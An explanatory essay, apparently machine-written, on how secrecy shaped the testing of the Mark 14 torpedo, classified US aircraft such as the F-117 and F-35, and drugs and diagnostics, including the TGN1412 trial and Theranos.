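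Whether practice shots would have revealed the fault is less certain. If 10% of torpedoes exploded early, about 30 shots would have given a 95% chance of at least one early explosion. At the Bureau's figure of 2%, the same chance would have required about 150. Either number seems modest for a whole fleet over several years. But even at 2%, the hundred shots near the equator had an 87% chance of producing an early explosion, and the Bureau remained confident after them. Perhaps the exploders in those trials were in better condition than those used in the war, or perhaps the Bureau discounted the early explosions. Fleet practice would have involved ordinary crews, ordinary maintenance, and people who had no stake in the design.

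Newport did see some early explosions, and in 1939 it reported them to the Bureau, which sent a physicist to investigate. In about a week he and his assistants found four causes and concluded that Newport's engineers were not using proper tests. The Bureau ordered corrections, but they were inadequate. Because a scientist from outside the station learned so much so quickly, secrecy seems to have done harm by keeping out experts as well as users. The Bureau also had a warning two years before the war and did too little about it.

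The depth fault does not meet the second condition, because the torpedo was not secret from the fleet. The test was feasible, since Lockwood needed only three torpedoes and a net. The older Mark 10 torpedo is a useful comparison because its simple contact exploder was not secret. It entered service in 1915, but the Bureau did not warn crews until January 1942 that it ran four feet too deep. More than 25 years of use throughout the fleet had not established the error.

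Secrecy does not explain the contact fault either. The fleet already had the same mechanism in the Mark 5, and the Bureau could have run the drop test in private with a crane and a steel plate. Newport had found in the late 1930s that friction could slow the firing pin, and fitted a stronger spring. Faster torpedoes then cancelled out the improvement, and evidently nobody retested the exploder at the new speed.

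### Money, isolation and disbelief

Cost is the main rival explanation. A torpedo was worth about $10,000, roughly as much as a fighter aircraft without its engine. The Naval Undersea Museum puts Newport's development budget at about $50,000 a year while the station was designing three new torpedoes. One live shot would have used up a torpedo worth a fifth of that budget, as well as the target. The Navy also had few Mark 14s and feared running out. The Bureau once declined the Chief of Naval Operations' offer of an old destroyer to shoot at. He would not allow a live warhead and wanted the Bureau to pay for refloating the ship if a torpedo hit it by mistake.

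Cost explains the lack of live shots well, and they might have been almost as rare without any secrecy. It is a weaker explanation for the other missing tests, because nets, cranes and practice shots were cheap. Rowland and Boyd also say that budget limits hurt the exploder project less than other underwater weapons. In 1943 Blandy told Newport that even peacetime funds would have paid for much of the work it was then doing. He also ordered that no torpedo device become standard until it had been tested in conditions as close as possible to battle, a rule that resembles the present law on operational tests.

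Newport's isolation, which secrecy worsened but did not create, also played a part. The station had a monopoly on American torpedoes from 1923, and Milford thinks politicians who wanted to keep jobs in New England probably encouraged this. The theory needed to understand the depth error was available in the 1930s, but most torpedo designers probably did not know it.

Enos puts more emphasis on the lack of an independent tester, since the same organisation designed, tested and accepted the torpedoes. Germany had the same arrangement, and its torpedoes had very similar faults. They ran too deep, and their magnetic and contact exploders often failed. A German board of inquiry blamed insufficient and unrealistic testing before the war. American torpedoes would therefore probably have had serious problems even if the Bureau had been much more open with the fleet.

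Once the war began, the greatest obstacle to fixing the torpedoes was officials' disbelief that they were faulty. Newport's tests in October 1941 had suggested that the Mark 14 ran four feet too deep, but the Bureau did not tell submarine commanders until the following spring. When captains complained, senior officers blamed bad aim, nerves or poor maintenance. By the end of the first year the Navy had replaced nearly a third of its submarine captains, though some probably deserved to be replaced. The captain of the Sargo disabled the magnetic feature on his first patrol and got into considerable trouble for it. Secrecy contributed to the delay, because crews were still barely familiar with the exploder, but it cannot explain why the Bureau took so long to believe the evidence it had been given.

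### The case for the Bureau

The Bureau had some reason to doubt the complaints. A report from Pearl Harbor in mid-1943 listed only nine contact exploder failures in more than 1,800 torpedoes fired, with over 600 hits. The figures were badly wrong, but they came from the submariners. Gundersen adds that a few captains secretly disabled the magnetic feature and then reported good results with the Mark 14, so the Bureau took their successes as evidence for the exploder. Some captains also reported hits with over 60% of their shots, while others with the same equipment managed under 10%. Even Lockwood, the Bureau's best-known critic, refused for some time to let his captains disable the magnetic feature.

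A more recent defence, the Naval Submarine League's *A New Perspective*, relies partly on records declassified in 1996. It describes two new magnetic exploders, as well as later versions of the Mark 6 in which current from the magnetic sensor went straight to an electrical detonator, with no solenoid or firing pin. It concludes that the Bureau was neither unresponsive nor bumbling. However, the manuals it cites date from October 1944 and March 1945, at least a year after the fleet had corrected the last major fault. They show that the Bureau's engineers learned from the failures, but not whether the Bureau tested enough before the war.

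*Damn the torpedoes*, a study from Montana State University, argues that failures are to be expected in such complex and risky technology, and that the Bureau's denials were predictable. That may well be true, and it strengthens the case for testing, because the more parts a weapon has that could fail, the less its designer can rely on having foreseen every failure.

### Secret weapons that did get tested

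The proximity fuze shows that a secret weapon can be extensively tested. The fuze was a small radio device that exploded an anti-aircraft shell near its target, so gunners no longer needed a direct hit. The United States developed it during the war and strictly compartmentalized information among the contractors who designed and produced it. Many details stayed classified until 1976.

According to *A New Perspective*, the Bureau required the fuze to work half the time before it could go into production. In the decisive trial, gunners shot down three drone aircraft and spared a fourth because the Army Air Force objected to losing such expensive targets. Three hits out of three is weak evidence, since a fuze that worked half the time would do that well in one such trial in eight. The magnetic exploder's 1926 test, with one success in two shots, would have met the same standard.

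The difference was in the testing that followed. The Bureau more or less stopped firing live torpedoes in 1926, whereas production fuzes were tested at seven existing proving grounds and seven more built for them. The Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins University was mainly responsible for quality control, which a branch of the military would normally have handled. Secrecy restricted what each person knew about the fuze's design, but it still allowed for many testers, proving grounds and targets.

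The fuze is not an entirely fair comparison, because it also had wartime money. Milford offers two peacetime comparisons. The Navy shared its secret work on radar with the Army and Bell Telephone Laboratories in 1937, and with the Radio Corporation of America a year later. The Bureau of Ordnance itself brought in three companies to help develop secret devices for aiming ships' guns. During both projects, Newport was working almost alone.

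The closest comparison is Japan's Type 93 torpedo, which burned its fuel in pure oxygen and had a far longer range than its American counterparts. Japan developed it between the early 1920s and 1935. The specialists who handled it were so secretive that the rest of a ship's crew generally did not know what was in the "secondary air tank". The Japanese navy still ran extensive live-fire tests against real ships, and Cox credits these with making the torpedo reliable. Japan spent more on this work than the Bureau could have.

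The Bureau could have run a smaller test by telling a few submarine crews about the magnetic exploder in the 1930s, as it told selected officers in 1941, and asking them to fire practice torpedoes under friendly ships. Each extra person told would have made a leak a little more likely, but a leak would have done less harm than the Bureau supposed because several rival navies were developing their own magnetic exploders. The crews would also have been testing a weapon their lives were going to depend on.

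## How do armed forces now test weapons that must stay secret?

Armed forces can test a weapon without revealing it by giving the testers security clearances, using closed ranges and classifying the results. The United States has the fullest public record of such testing. Its closed ranges have sometimes made tests more realistic than they could have been on open ranges. But American law does not explicitly require independent testing of every classified programme, and since 2025 the office that checks the tests has had far fewer staff.

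### The test office and its powers

Before the Second World War, one Navy organisation designed, tested and accepted the Mark 14 torpedo. By law, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office is known as DOT&E, now provides an outside check on major weapons. The president nominates the Director and the Senate confirms the choice, according to MeriTalk's *DoD Downsizing Operational Test and Evaluation Office*. Congress created the office in 1983. According to a letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026), it did so after scandals over the M16 rifle, which malfunctioned in Vietnam, and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun, which failed its tests.

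Military teams run the trials, but under the U.S. Code they may not begin an operational test of a major weapon until the Director has approved the plan and its funding in writing. The Director also decides how many copies of the weapon to buy for testing. After the test, the Director must report whether it was adequate and whether the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. The Secretary of Defense may add comments but may not change the report before it goes to Congress. The Pentagon may not approve full production until the defence committees have received the report.

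This procedure doesn't require publicity, so it can work for a secret weapon if the Director's staff have the right clearances. However, it applies only to "major defense acquisition programs". The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, lists classified programmes among the work that can fall outside that category. The Director can add such programmes to the office's oversight list. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) raises the question of whether Congress needs to explicitly require that oversight.

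### Who gets in

The most sensitive weapons belong to special access programmes, which restrict who can see information more tightly than Top Secret rules do. According to War on the Rocks, under a 1972 regulation research was generally supposed to stay unclassified unless it was an unusually significant breakthrough unknown to other countries. Stealth technology qualified as such a breakthrough, and stealth programmes stayed outside the normal system for buying weapons.

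Outsiders use many of that system's controls to check a programme. Smith, Shulman and Leonard (1996), in *Application of F-117 Acquisition Strategy to Other Programs*, found that the government had waived many of them for the F-117 stealth fighter. They thought other programmes should follow the F-117 in giving the programme office more authority and putting very few performance requirements in the contract. But they did not think other programmes could or should reproduce all of the F-117's special circumstances.

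The best-known closed range is Area 51 in Nevada. Richelson (2013), introducing a collection of declassified documents, describes a radar test facility that a contractor agreed to move there in 1959. The facility measured how easily radar could detect a mock-up of the A-12 spy plane, more than two years before the first A-12 arrived. In the 1970s, a complex of real and replica Soviet radars grew up around a nearby lake, arranged to imitate Soviet air defences. The Air Force also flew Soviet MiG fighters at the site, including a MiG-17 that made 172 flights in 55 days in 1969.

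The United States had acquired much of this equipment covertly and could hardly have displayed it on an open range. Secrecy therefore let testers imitate the enemy more closely than they otherwise could have.

Secrecy could also keep out people who knew the enemy well. Richelson reports that in March 1984, five months after the Air Force declared the F-117 ready, a CIA office was still seeking 25 new clearances so that its air defence and aircraft specialists could study how well stealth aircraft could get through Soviet defences. The following year, a Top Secret figure in an intelligence estimate turned out to come from *Aviation Week*, a magazine that had guessed at the stealth fighter's shape and got it badly wrong. Richelson takes this as a sign that the Air Force may have limited what intelligence analysts could learn. However, the CIA had already given the stealth programme some analysis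 of Soviet threats, and Richelson does not connect the exclusion of analysts to any fault in the aircraft.

Even people with access may find their questions unwelcome. In 1961 the CIA's inspector general, Lyman Kirkpatrick, visited Area 51 and doubted that the A-12 would survive real operations. Richard Bissell, whose directorate ran the project, questioned whether Kirkpatrick should get involved in that subject.

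### The F-117's night shifts

Secrecy can also change the conditions of a test. For years, the F-117 flew only at night from its base at Tonopah, a remote airfield in Nevada. According to HarpGamer's *Nighthawk Memories*, crews flew in from Las Vegas on Monday, shifted their body clocks to night work for a couple of days and went home on Friday. Air & Space Forces Magazine adds that twelve-hour days were common.

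Two pilots died in F-117 crashes during these years. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *When Secrets Crash* (2001), Major Ross Mulhare told a colleague that he was tired and "couldn't shake it" before taking off at 1:13 a.m. on 11 July 1986. About half an hour later, his aircraft dived into a hillside near Bakersfield, California. The Air Force flew the F-117 so late at night to keep people from seeing its unusual shape.

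It is less clear that fatigue caused the crash. *When the Classified Crashes*, on the aviation history site Check-Six, reports that Air Force investigators gave the probable cause as "controlled flight into terrain", meaning that the pilot flew the aircraft into the ground. They found that the engines were running and that he had not tried to eject. The X-Hunters, another enthusiasts' site, reports that investigators thought he became disoriented in a turn because he had no visual cues. A tired pilot might well be more easily disoriented, but neither account mentions an official finding of fatigue.

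StrategyPage's *Warplanes* (2001) attributes both Mulhare's crash and the next one to fatigue, without giving a source. The second pilot, Major Michael Stewart, crashed at 8:33 p.m. on a Wednesday in October 1987, so late hours are a less obvious explanation for his crash. Secrecy may have contributed to one of the deaths by determining when pilots flew, but the only direct evidence is a single overheard remark.

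The Air Force investigated Stewart's crash in detail despite the secrecy, producing a 322-page report that covered maintenance, radio communications and the pilot's condition. But secrecy hindered the search. The search team's leader later said the team could have found the aircraft much sooner if it had been given existing information, including a satellite's detection of a hot spot near the crash.

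Night flying was realistic, because the F-117 also operated mainly at night in war, but the disguises limited what the flights could test. Check-Six reports that on Mulhare's last flight the F-117 carried devices that made it visible to civilian radar, and its transponder identified it as an A-7, an ordinary attack aircraft. Such a flight could train a pilot, but the Air Force had to use a closed range to test how well the F-117 avoided detection.

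Outsiders could check the F-117's record more easily after the Pentagon acknowledged that the aircraft existed. The Defense Department claimed that 80% of the aircraft's bombs hit their targets in the 1991 Gulf War. Richelson notes that the GAO put the figure between 41% and 60%, though it still called the F-117 highly effective.

### Testing against a simulated enemy

The F-35 stealth fighter is publicly known, but many of its capabilities are secret. Its operational test combined open-air flights with 64 missions in the Joint Simulation Environment, a simulator at a naval air station in Maryland. The law prohibits relying on simulation alone, but not combining it with real flights.

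According to DOT&E, the simulator runs a model of the aircraft and its mission systems, called "F-35 In-A-Box", inside a detailed simulation of enemy threats. FLYING's *Snowballing Delays In F-35 Development Lead To Increased DOD Risk, GAO Says* adds that the simulator runs the aircraft's mission software as well as models, so errors in that software can show up in the simulation. The test plan called for missions against the modern weapons of a "near-peer" enemy, one with forces almost as capable as America's. The missions were to include these weapons "in realistic densities", in DOT&E's words. A pilot at war with such an enemy would face many of them at once.

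Simulation also hides the aircraft from foreign observers. A satellite can photograph a test range, and American officials were already worried in 1962 about what Soviet satellites might learn from Area 51. But according to Host's *Pentagon delays F-35 full-rate production decision by 13 months*, the Pentagon's stated reason for the simulator was the need to test the F-35 against advanced threats that it could not replicate on a range. Hiding the aircraft's capabilities may have been a further advantage, but the public record does not show that officials chose simulation for this reason.

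Before the simulator could be used for the official trials, its developers had to verify, validate and accredit it. Verification checks that a simulation works as its designers intended, and validation checks that its results match reality closely enough for the purpose. Accreditation is the official decision to accept it for a particular use. Developers can validate a flight simulator for the weapons on a range by recreating real flights and comparing the results. But the Pentagon needed this simulator mainly for weapons that the range did not have, or did not have in large enough numbers. For those, the simulation depends more heavily on intelligence about the enemy, and an error in that intelligence could affect every trial.

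The simulator took years longer than planned.

| Date | Forecast or event |
|---|---|
| Original plan | Simulator ready by about 2017 |
| October 2019 | Pentagon moves the full-production decision from December 2019 to December 2020 or January 2021 |
| 2020 | DOT&E expects the trials in mid to late 2021 |
| 2021 | DOT&E has no official date for the trials |
| January 2023 | Programme hopes to finish by the end of August |
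| 21 September 2023 | Testers finish the 64 trials |
| March 2024 | Pentagon approves full production |

The production decision therefore came more than four years after the date expected in early 2019. The simulator was the main obstacle. The last open-air weapons trial was in June 2021, but the simulator was still not ready in January 2023, according to Navy Times' *DOD delays key F-35 tests, lowering chance of 2023 production decision* (2023). Breaking Defense (2023) attributed the delay to technical problems and the pandemic. Defense Daily reported that the programme had also taken over work on the simulator from Lockheed Martin, the aircraft's maker. None of these sources lists secrecy as a cause.

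The delay did little to slow production. By the time the trials ended, Lockheed had built over 900 F-35s, all officially in "low-rate" production. The law requires an operational test before a weapon can leave that stage, but it sets no obvious limit on how long the stage can last.

By the rule of three, even 64 successes in 64 trials would have been compatible with a failure rate of up to about 5%. That limit would have applied only to the threats in the simulation. The actual results are secret. In February 2024, DOT&E sent a classified report to the officials deciding on production. DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*, a chapter of its public annual report for 2024, leaves out all the findings on effectiveness.

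The public chapter discloses several gaps in later testing. DOT&E had told the test team to keep measuring the radar signature of two aircraft of each type in flight, but the team had made no further measurements. Cybersecurity testers could use only permanently grounded aircraft, and they had to avoid potentially disruptive tests because other engineers needed the same aircraft to develop software. In July 2024 the Air Force began accepting F-35s with new computers and a reduced version of their software. DOT&E did not expect dedicated operational testing of these aircraft until mid to late fiscal 2026, about two years later.

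Late software and a lack of suitable aircraft explain much of this. The test programme had become more open to some foreigners, with British and Australian teams joining the American one in fiscal 2024.

### The 2025 cuts

On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered large cuts to the test office's staff. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) said an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that made it harder to get the best weapons to the forces quickly. Hegseth expected to save $300 million a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon's Independent Test Office* (2025).

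The posts listed in GAO's report add up to 89 authorised civilian positions in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 in January 2026. The letter from Warren's office puts the starting figure at 126, also citing the GAO. The number of programmes on the oversight list fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, though the staff cuts were only one of several reasons.

The GAO found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had too much work and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. It warned that troops could receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls", as Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reported.

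The letter from the Office of Senator Warren quotes the GAO's finding that the reorganisation restricted the staff's access to the secure rooms where they can read and discuss highly classified material. Staff also went about two months without access to a central collection of test data, because Hegseth's order had ended the contract of the institute that managed it. The GAO suggested that the office might need more secure workspace and a data collection run by the Pentagon.

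A shortage of cleared staff probably does more harm to a secret programme than to an open one. If the test office misses a fault in a weapon that the public knows about, journalists, academics or allied buyers may still find it. A special access programme has few other independent checks. The shortage in this case came from a decision to save money and move faster, but secrecy makes it harder for anyone else to do the missing work.

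According to the letter, the GAO heard concerns that the armed services might be avoiding operational tests by using faster routes for buying weapons. In February 2026 the test office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on one of these routes.

Congress has partly resisted the cuts. The defence act for fiscal 2026 required the Secretary to request enough money for the Director to carry out the office's legal duties. In August 2026, Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, argued that the Pentagon was not meeting this requirement and had still not produced an analysis to justify the cuts. They asked Hegseth to reverse the cuts.

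They also objected that the office had removed all its unclassified annual reports from its website by 31 July. One of these was the 2024 report, which had revealed the missing radar measurements on the F-35. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) covered the dispute at the end of August. The law allows a classified annual report but requires the Director to give Congress an unclassified version at the same time.

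## Why are medicines tested on patients although their makers keep secrets?

Drug companies keep many secrets, yet they test most new medicines on hundreds or thousands of outsiders before selling them, because regulators will not license a new medicine without trials in people. The law also makes trials easier for secretive companies to accept by protecting their inventions and letting them show trade secrets to the regulator in confidence. Secrecy does more damage after a trial, when results go unpublished. It also does damage where no regulator demands trials, as with the blood tests of the American company Theranos.

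### Who learns what during a trial

A company usually applies for a patent on a new drug before giving it to anyone, because it could lose the right to a patent by describing the drug publicly first. The patent office normally publishes the application after 18 months. Rivals can then read what the molecule is, but they generally may not sell it until the patent expires, usually 20 years after the application. A patient who gave a tablet to a rival's chemists would therefore reveal little. The Navy had no such protection for its magnetic exploder, since an enemy would not respect a patent.

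Those 20 years keep running during the trials, so a patent also gives the company a reason to hurry. (American and European law can restore part of the lost time.)

A drug company can keep the details of how it makes a drug secret from competitors. It must show them to the regulator, which keeps them confidential. In the US, the rules of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally stop it from even acknowledging an application for an unapproved drug unless the company has made the application's existence public. But since 1962 American law has required evidence from well-controlled trials in people before the FDA approves a new drug, and a company can't skip these trials to protect its secrets.

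Secrecy can even improve a trial. In many large trials, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is getting the drug and who is getting a placebo. Only a monitoring board of independent experts sees the interim results for each group, and it can recommend stopping the trial if the drug is doing harm. If doctors knew the early results, they might treat or assess their patients differently.

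| Information | Who sees it during the trial | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|
| The molecule | Patent office, regulator | The patent application, usually after 18 months |
| Manufacturing details | Regulator | Usually nothing |
| Plan of the trial | Regulator, ethics committee | A summary on a public register, except for many Phase 1 trials |
| Interim results for each group | Monitoring board | Usually nothing until the trial ends |
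| Final results | Company, regulator | A summary on the register, sometimes years later |

A 2007 American law requires companies to register most drug trials on a public website, ClinicalTrials.gov, and to post results within about a year of the trial's end. Phase 1 trials are exempt. A company still seeking its first approval for a drug can delay posting results by up to two more years. PharmTech (2019) reported that, according to an expert panel, companies had been very reluctant to register planned trials only a few years earlier but now regarded registration as standard procedure.

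Rejections have become more public too. When the FDA turns down a drug, it explains why in a "complete response letter" to the company. HMP Global Learning Network's *FDA Publishes 200 Complete Response Letters* cites a 2015 FDA analysis, which found that companies left 85% of the agency's concerns about safety and efficacy out of their public statements. When the FDA wanted a new trial, companies omitted this 40% of the time.

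On 10 July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 complete response letters. They all concerned drugs it had since approved, and most were already public (Wicks and Butler, *Radical Transparency or Radical Redundancy?*, 2025). On 4 September it made a bigger change by releasing 89 letters about applications that were still pending or that companies had withdrawn. Such letters had never been public before, according to Wicks and Butler's *Radical Transparency, Act II* (2025). The FDA also said it would release future letters promptly (Latham & Watkins, *FDA Publishes Complete Response Letters for Unapproved Drug Applications*, 2025). One lawyer was concerned that this may break the agency's own disclosure rules (RAPS, *FDA to publish CRLs promptly as drugs are rejected*).

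### Six men in London

TGN1412 was an antibody that the company TeGenero hoped would treat leukaemia and diseases such as rheumatoid arthritis. It stimulated T cells, a type of white blood cell. Its first trial in people began in London on 13 March 2006, in a unit run by Parexel, a firm that conducts trials for drug companies.

The Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007) describes TeGenero's plan to test 32 healthy volunteers in four groups of eight, with six in each group receiving the drug and two a placebo. On the first morning, staff started the first volunteer's infusion at 8:00 and another volunteer's every ten minutes after that. The sixth man to receive the drug got it at 9:00. Symptoms began one to two hours after dosing, so all six had received the drug by the time the first could have fallen ill.

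The drug had set off a cytokine storm, a dangerous excess of the chemical signals that immune cells send one another. All six men were in intensive care by midnight. Some stayed for up to 16 days, according to NIBSC (2016), the British laboratory that investigated the drug afterwards. All six survived.

Secrecy does little to explain these injuries. TeGenero had told the ethics committee that the drug might cause cytokine release, but considered the risk low. Neither the committee nor the British medicines regulator, the MHRA, questioned the gap between doses. Waiting a day after the first dose would have delayed the trial only slightly and would probably have spared five of the six men. The design was also fairly typical. When the Society later obtained data on other first trials in healthy volunteers, the median first group had eight people, six of whom received the drug.

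The Society also criticised TeGenero for treating the lack of an effect in laboratory and animal experiments as a sign of safety. It cited the rule of three as a warning against doing this with small samples. *TGN1412*, a later review, adds that monkeys given the drug had released low levels of cytokines, which should have prompted more caution, and that TeGenero had run too few tests on human cells. The company could have run more of those tests without telling any outsiders.

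### What the inquiry wanted shared

The British government asked Gordon Duff, a professor of medicine, to lead an inquiry. Its final report, published in December 2006, made 22 recommendations. The report found that the studies before the trial had met the regulations but "did not predict a safe dose for use in humans" (quoted in O'Donnell, 2007, *Trial Catastrophe Lends Impetus to Reform*).

In its third recommendation, the inquiry asked companies, research funders and regulators to speed up the collection of unpublished laboratory and animal results that bear on human safety, with the eventual goal of an open-access database. Its interim report had already suggested sharing trial information much more freely, even from unsuccessful trials, according to Chemistry World's *Experts release interim report on UK clinical trials*. But the final report acknowledged that greater sharing would need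 wider discussion with industry and academia.

Secrecy hindered outsiders trying to learn from the accident. At first, the volunteers' families could not get the trial's protocol, which sets out its design. The MHRA released the protocol and other documents three weeks after the accident, but it blanked out some of the biological reasoning and planned measurements, citing commercial or other confidentiality.

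In August 2006 the Royal Statistical Society asked the MHRA for the designs of other first trials in humans and the serious reactions they had caused. The agency initially refused because of the cost. It kept trial designs and safety reports in separate databases with no common identifiers, so staff had to extract the information by hand. Even a regulator that sees everything in confidence may therefore be unable to say how dangerous such trials are.

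Regulators can still act on information they do not publish. After the accident, the MHRA identified six other first trials of higher-risk drugs that had not yet started, and all six sponsors agreed to suspend their plans until they had expert advice.

### Rennes, ten years later

In January 2016, a Phase 1 trial in Rennes, France, injured at least five men, one of whom died. They fell ill after several daily doses of BIA 10-2474, a drug from the Portuguese company Bial that blocks an enzyme called FAAH. In the London trial, the harm had appeared within hours of a single dose. French government inspectors later criticised the company running the Rennes trial for giving the other volunteers another dose the morning after the first man had gone to hospital. As in London, more caution between doses would probably have protected people, without requiring any publicity.

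The dispute over the data began within days. The British Pharmacological Society's statement that month, *Improve early access to data from catastrophic clinical trials*, noted that EU rules treated data from early human trials as commercially sensitive. The signatories asked for the study design and protocol, the full file on the drug and the records of the batch used. They wanted pharmacologists to help work out the cause, and thought other trials might need to change or stop in the meantime. The French regulator soon released the protocol, but scientists kept asking for more of the underlying data.

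A month's delay could matter a great deal to anyone running a similar trial. The signatories compared medicine with aviation, where companies share information about accidents and near misses and ground aircraft if necessary. Their proposal applied after a catastrophe, when the benefit to other volunteers is greatest and the drug has probably lost most of its commercial value, so Bial would not have had to publish everything before the trial.

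### Trials that nobody hears about

In a 1980 trial of lorcainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, more people died in the group taking the drug than in the comparison group. The researchers put this down to chance. The company abandoned lorcainide for commercial reasons, and the study went unpublished for over a decade, according to TEDMED's *Ben Goldacre*. Meanwhile, doctors gave similar drugs to many other patients, and some died as a result. The researchers eventually published their results, which they said might have provided an early warning.

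Lorcainide had been tested on patients, so secrecy did not shorten the trial. But the trial lost most of its value because few people knew the result. Earlier publication might not have changed doctors' minds, because the researchers themselves had not believed the result. But others could at least have compared it with results for similar drugs.

Goldacre (2013), in *Alltrials*, his written evidence to the British Parliament, argued that the withholding of trial results was widespread. He cited a systematic review that estimated that only half of all trials were published, and that trials with positive results were twice as likely to be published. Academics as well as companies withheld results, so commercial secrecy cannot be the only cause. He also cited a 2012 audit that found that four in five trials had missed the American deadline for posting results. He wanted disclosure to cover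 old trials as well as new ones, because most medicines prescribed in Britain had come to market at least a decade earlier.

Ben Goldacre's *Bad Pharma* (2012) gives an example closer to TGN1412. About ten years before the London trial, a researcher gave one person an antibody that attached to the same receptor as TGN1412 and to two other receptors. The person became unwell, but the result was not published. It is hard to know what difference publication would have made, since TeGenero already knew of the danger and had dismissed it. But a report of a reaction in a person might have persuaded the reviewers to ask for a longer gap between doses.

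### The case for keeping results confidential

Companies have good reasons to keep some trial results secret. Trials are expensive, and a patent on a molecule does not stop rivals from learning from its trials. A rival that reads about a failure can avoid repeating it without having paid for the trial. If companies had to publish all their results, they might run fewer trials of risky drugs. Early results can also mislead patients and investors, and detailed records can identify participants.

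Tighter rules on trials also have drawbacks. The head of Britain's BioIndustry Association welcomed the Duff report but warned against delaying research or driving it overseas.

Critics reply that the volunteers took risks for the sake of medical knowledge. Goldacre argues that companies mislead these volunteers by withholding the results. He adds that deleting unflattering data from a trial is misconduct, yet leaving out whole trials has no professional consequences. He also cites the European Ombudsman's view that releasing full trial reports, with patients' details removed, was not a significant administrative burden.

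The commercial argument for secrecy is stronger for manufacturing methods than for reports of harm. A company that reveals that a type of drug is dangerous loses an advantage over its rivals, but the volunteers in their trials are safer and nobody spends money repeating the mistake.

Companies can also share safety data without naming their drugs. From 1991 to 1998, a trade association of European Phase 1 units pooled reports of serious adverse events in confidence. The Royal Statistical Society says the units recorded 128 of these events in 65,205 volunteer entries into trials, or about one in 500. But the association disbanded in 2003 as its membership fell, and its successor did not share such data. The pooled figures also lacked details of doses and trial designs, so no one could have used them to tell whether ten minutes between dosing one volunteer and the next was too short.

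### Theranos and the missing duty to test

Theranos promised to run many common blood tests on a drop or two of blood from a finger. *Against 'instantaneous' expertise* describes how the company began offering the tests to customers of the pharmacy chain Walgreens in 2013. *Sorry you asked?* puts the company's value at $9 billion in 2014 and at nothing by 2018. Most of its investors were wealthy individuals, while large drug and biotechnology companies generally stayed away.

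A gap in American regulation let Theranos start selling its tests without the kind of trials a drug needs. The FDA reviews many test kits before manufacturers can sell them to laboratories. MedTech Dive explains that a laboratory-developed test, by contrast, is one that a single laboratory both creates and uses. The FDA maintained that it could regulate such tests as medical devices, but it had traditionally chosen not to enforce most of the rules. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of Laboratory-Developed Tests (LDTs)* calls this policy "enforcement discretion".

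Other federal rules covered the laboratories themselves. Under a 1988 law known as CLIA, certified laboratories must regularly analyse identical samples from an approved supplier, to check that their results are accurate enough. These checks are useful, but prepared samples may show little about a new way of drawing blood from customers in a pharmacy.

Ioannidis (*Stealth research*, 2015) noted that Theranos had appeared in the Wall Street Journal, Fortune and other business publications but not in the peer-reviewed medical literature. On 5 January 2015 he searched PubMed, a database of medical papers, and found only two papers by Theranos employees, both on unrelated subjects. According to BioSpace's *JAMA Questions Theranos's Approach to Science*, he wrote that stealth research "creates total ambiguity about what evidence can be trusted". He later told The Stanford Daily that the company's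 lawyers had tried to get him to recant or soften his criticism.

Other start-ups published almost as little. A later Stanford analysis, reported by Healthcare Dive, found that 22 of 47 health start-ups that had been valued at over $1 billion had no highly cited medical papers. This measure is rough, because a good paper may be too recent to have many citations. *Voice is the New Blood*, a study of companies that use AI to look for signs of illness in people's voices, cites evidence that publishing does not affect a start-up's valuation. If so, such firms have little commercial reason to publish unless a regulator or customer requires it.

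### Sixty people in Phoenix

An outside test of Theranos was fairly easy to run. In *Evaluation of direct-to-consumer low-volume lab tests in healthy adults* (2016), Kidd, Hoffman and colleagues compared the company's tests with those of two large conventional laboratories, Quest and LabCorp. They recruited 60 healthy adults in Phoenix, Arizona, and collected all the blood in five days in July 2015.

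Each person gave blood four times within six and a half hours. The first and last samples came from a vein, and the researchers divided each into six tubes for Quest and LabCorp. In between, each person had one finger-prick test at each of two Theranos retail sites. The researchers compared 22 common measurements. They did not need to know how Theranos worked. They deliberately treated all three companies as black boxes, both to protect the integrity of the tests and because doctors also have to rely on results without knowing how a laboratory produced them.

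| Result | Theranos | Quest | LabCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurements missing | 2.2% | 0% | 0.2% |
| Measurements outside the laboratory's normal range | 12.2% | 7.5% | 8.3% |

Theranos's odds of reporting an abnormal result were about 1.6 times those of Quest and LabCorp. Its total cholesterol results were also about 9.3% lower than theirs, while Quest and LabCorp differed from each other by less than 2%. The federal limit for total error in this test is 10%, so a consistent error of 9.3% leaves almost no room for random error. Kidd and colleagues warned that differences between laboratories could lead doctors to start patients on cholesterol-lowering statins unnecessarily, or fail to start them when needed.

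All the volunteers in the comparison were healthy, so it gives little evidence about accuracy in people with serious diseases. The three services differed significantly on 15 of the 22 measurements, and some of those differences were between Quest and LabCorp. Black-box access let the researchers show that Theranos's tests had a problem, but they couldn't tell whether the errors came from the finger prick, the handling of the blood or the machines, because the company kept the details secret.

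Theranos meets two of the conditions for blaming a missing test on secrecy, because a comparison like this was feasible before the launch and would probably have revealed the cholesterol error. It is less clear that secrecy was the reason nobody published one. In 2022 a jury convicted Elizabeth Holmes, the company's founder, of defrauding investors, so she may have feared a bad result more than a leak. A duty to test would have helped whichever she feared more, because Theranos would have had to show a regulator its results before selling anything.

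### The gap in 2026

In May 2024 the FDA issued a rule that would have phased out its lenient policy on laboratory-developed tests over four years and subjected most of them to the rules for medical devices. Laboratories sued, arguing that the rule would stifle innovation and add over $1 billion a year in compliance costs, according to Axios' *Court tosses lab developed test rule* (2025). On 31 March 2025 a federal judge in Texas struck the rule down, finding that Congress had set up a separate system for laboratories and had not given the FDA this power. The FDA did not appeal and formally withdrew the rule on 19 September, as Clinical Lab Products' *FDA Withdraws Final Rule Regulating Lab Developed Tests* reported.

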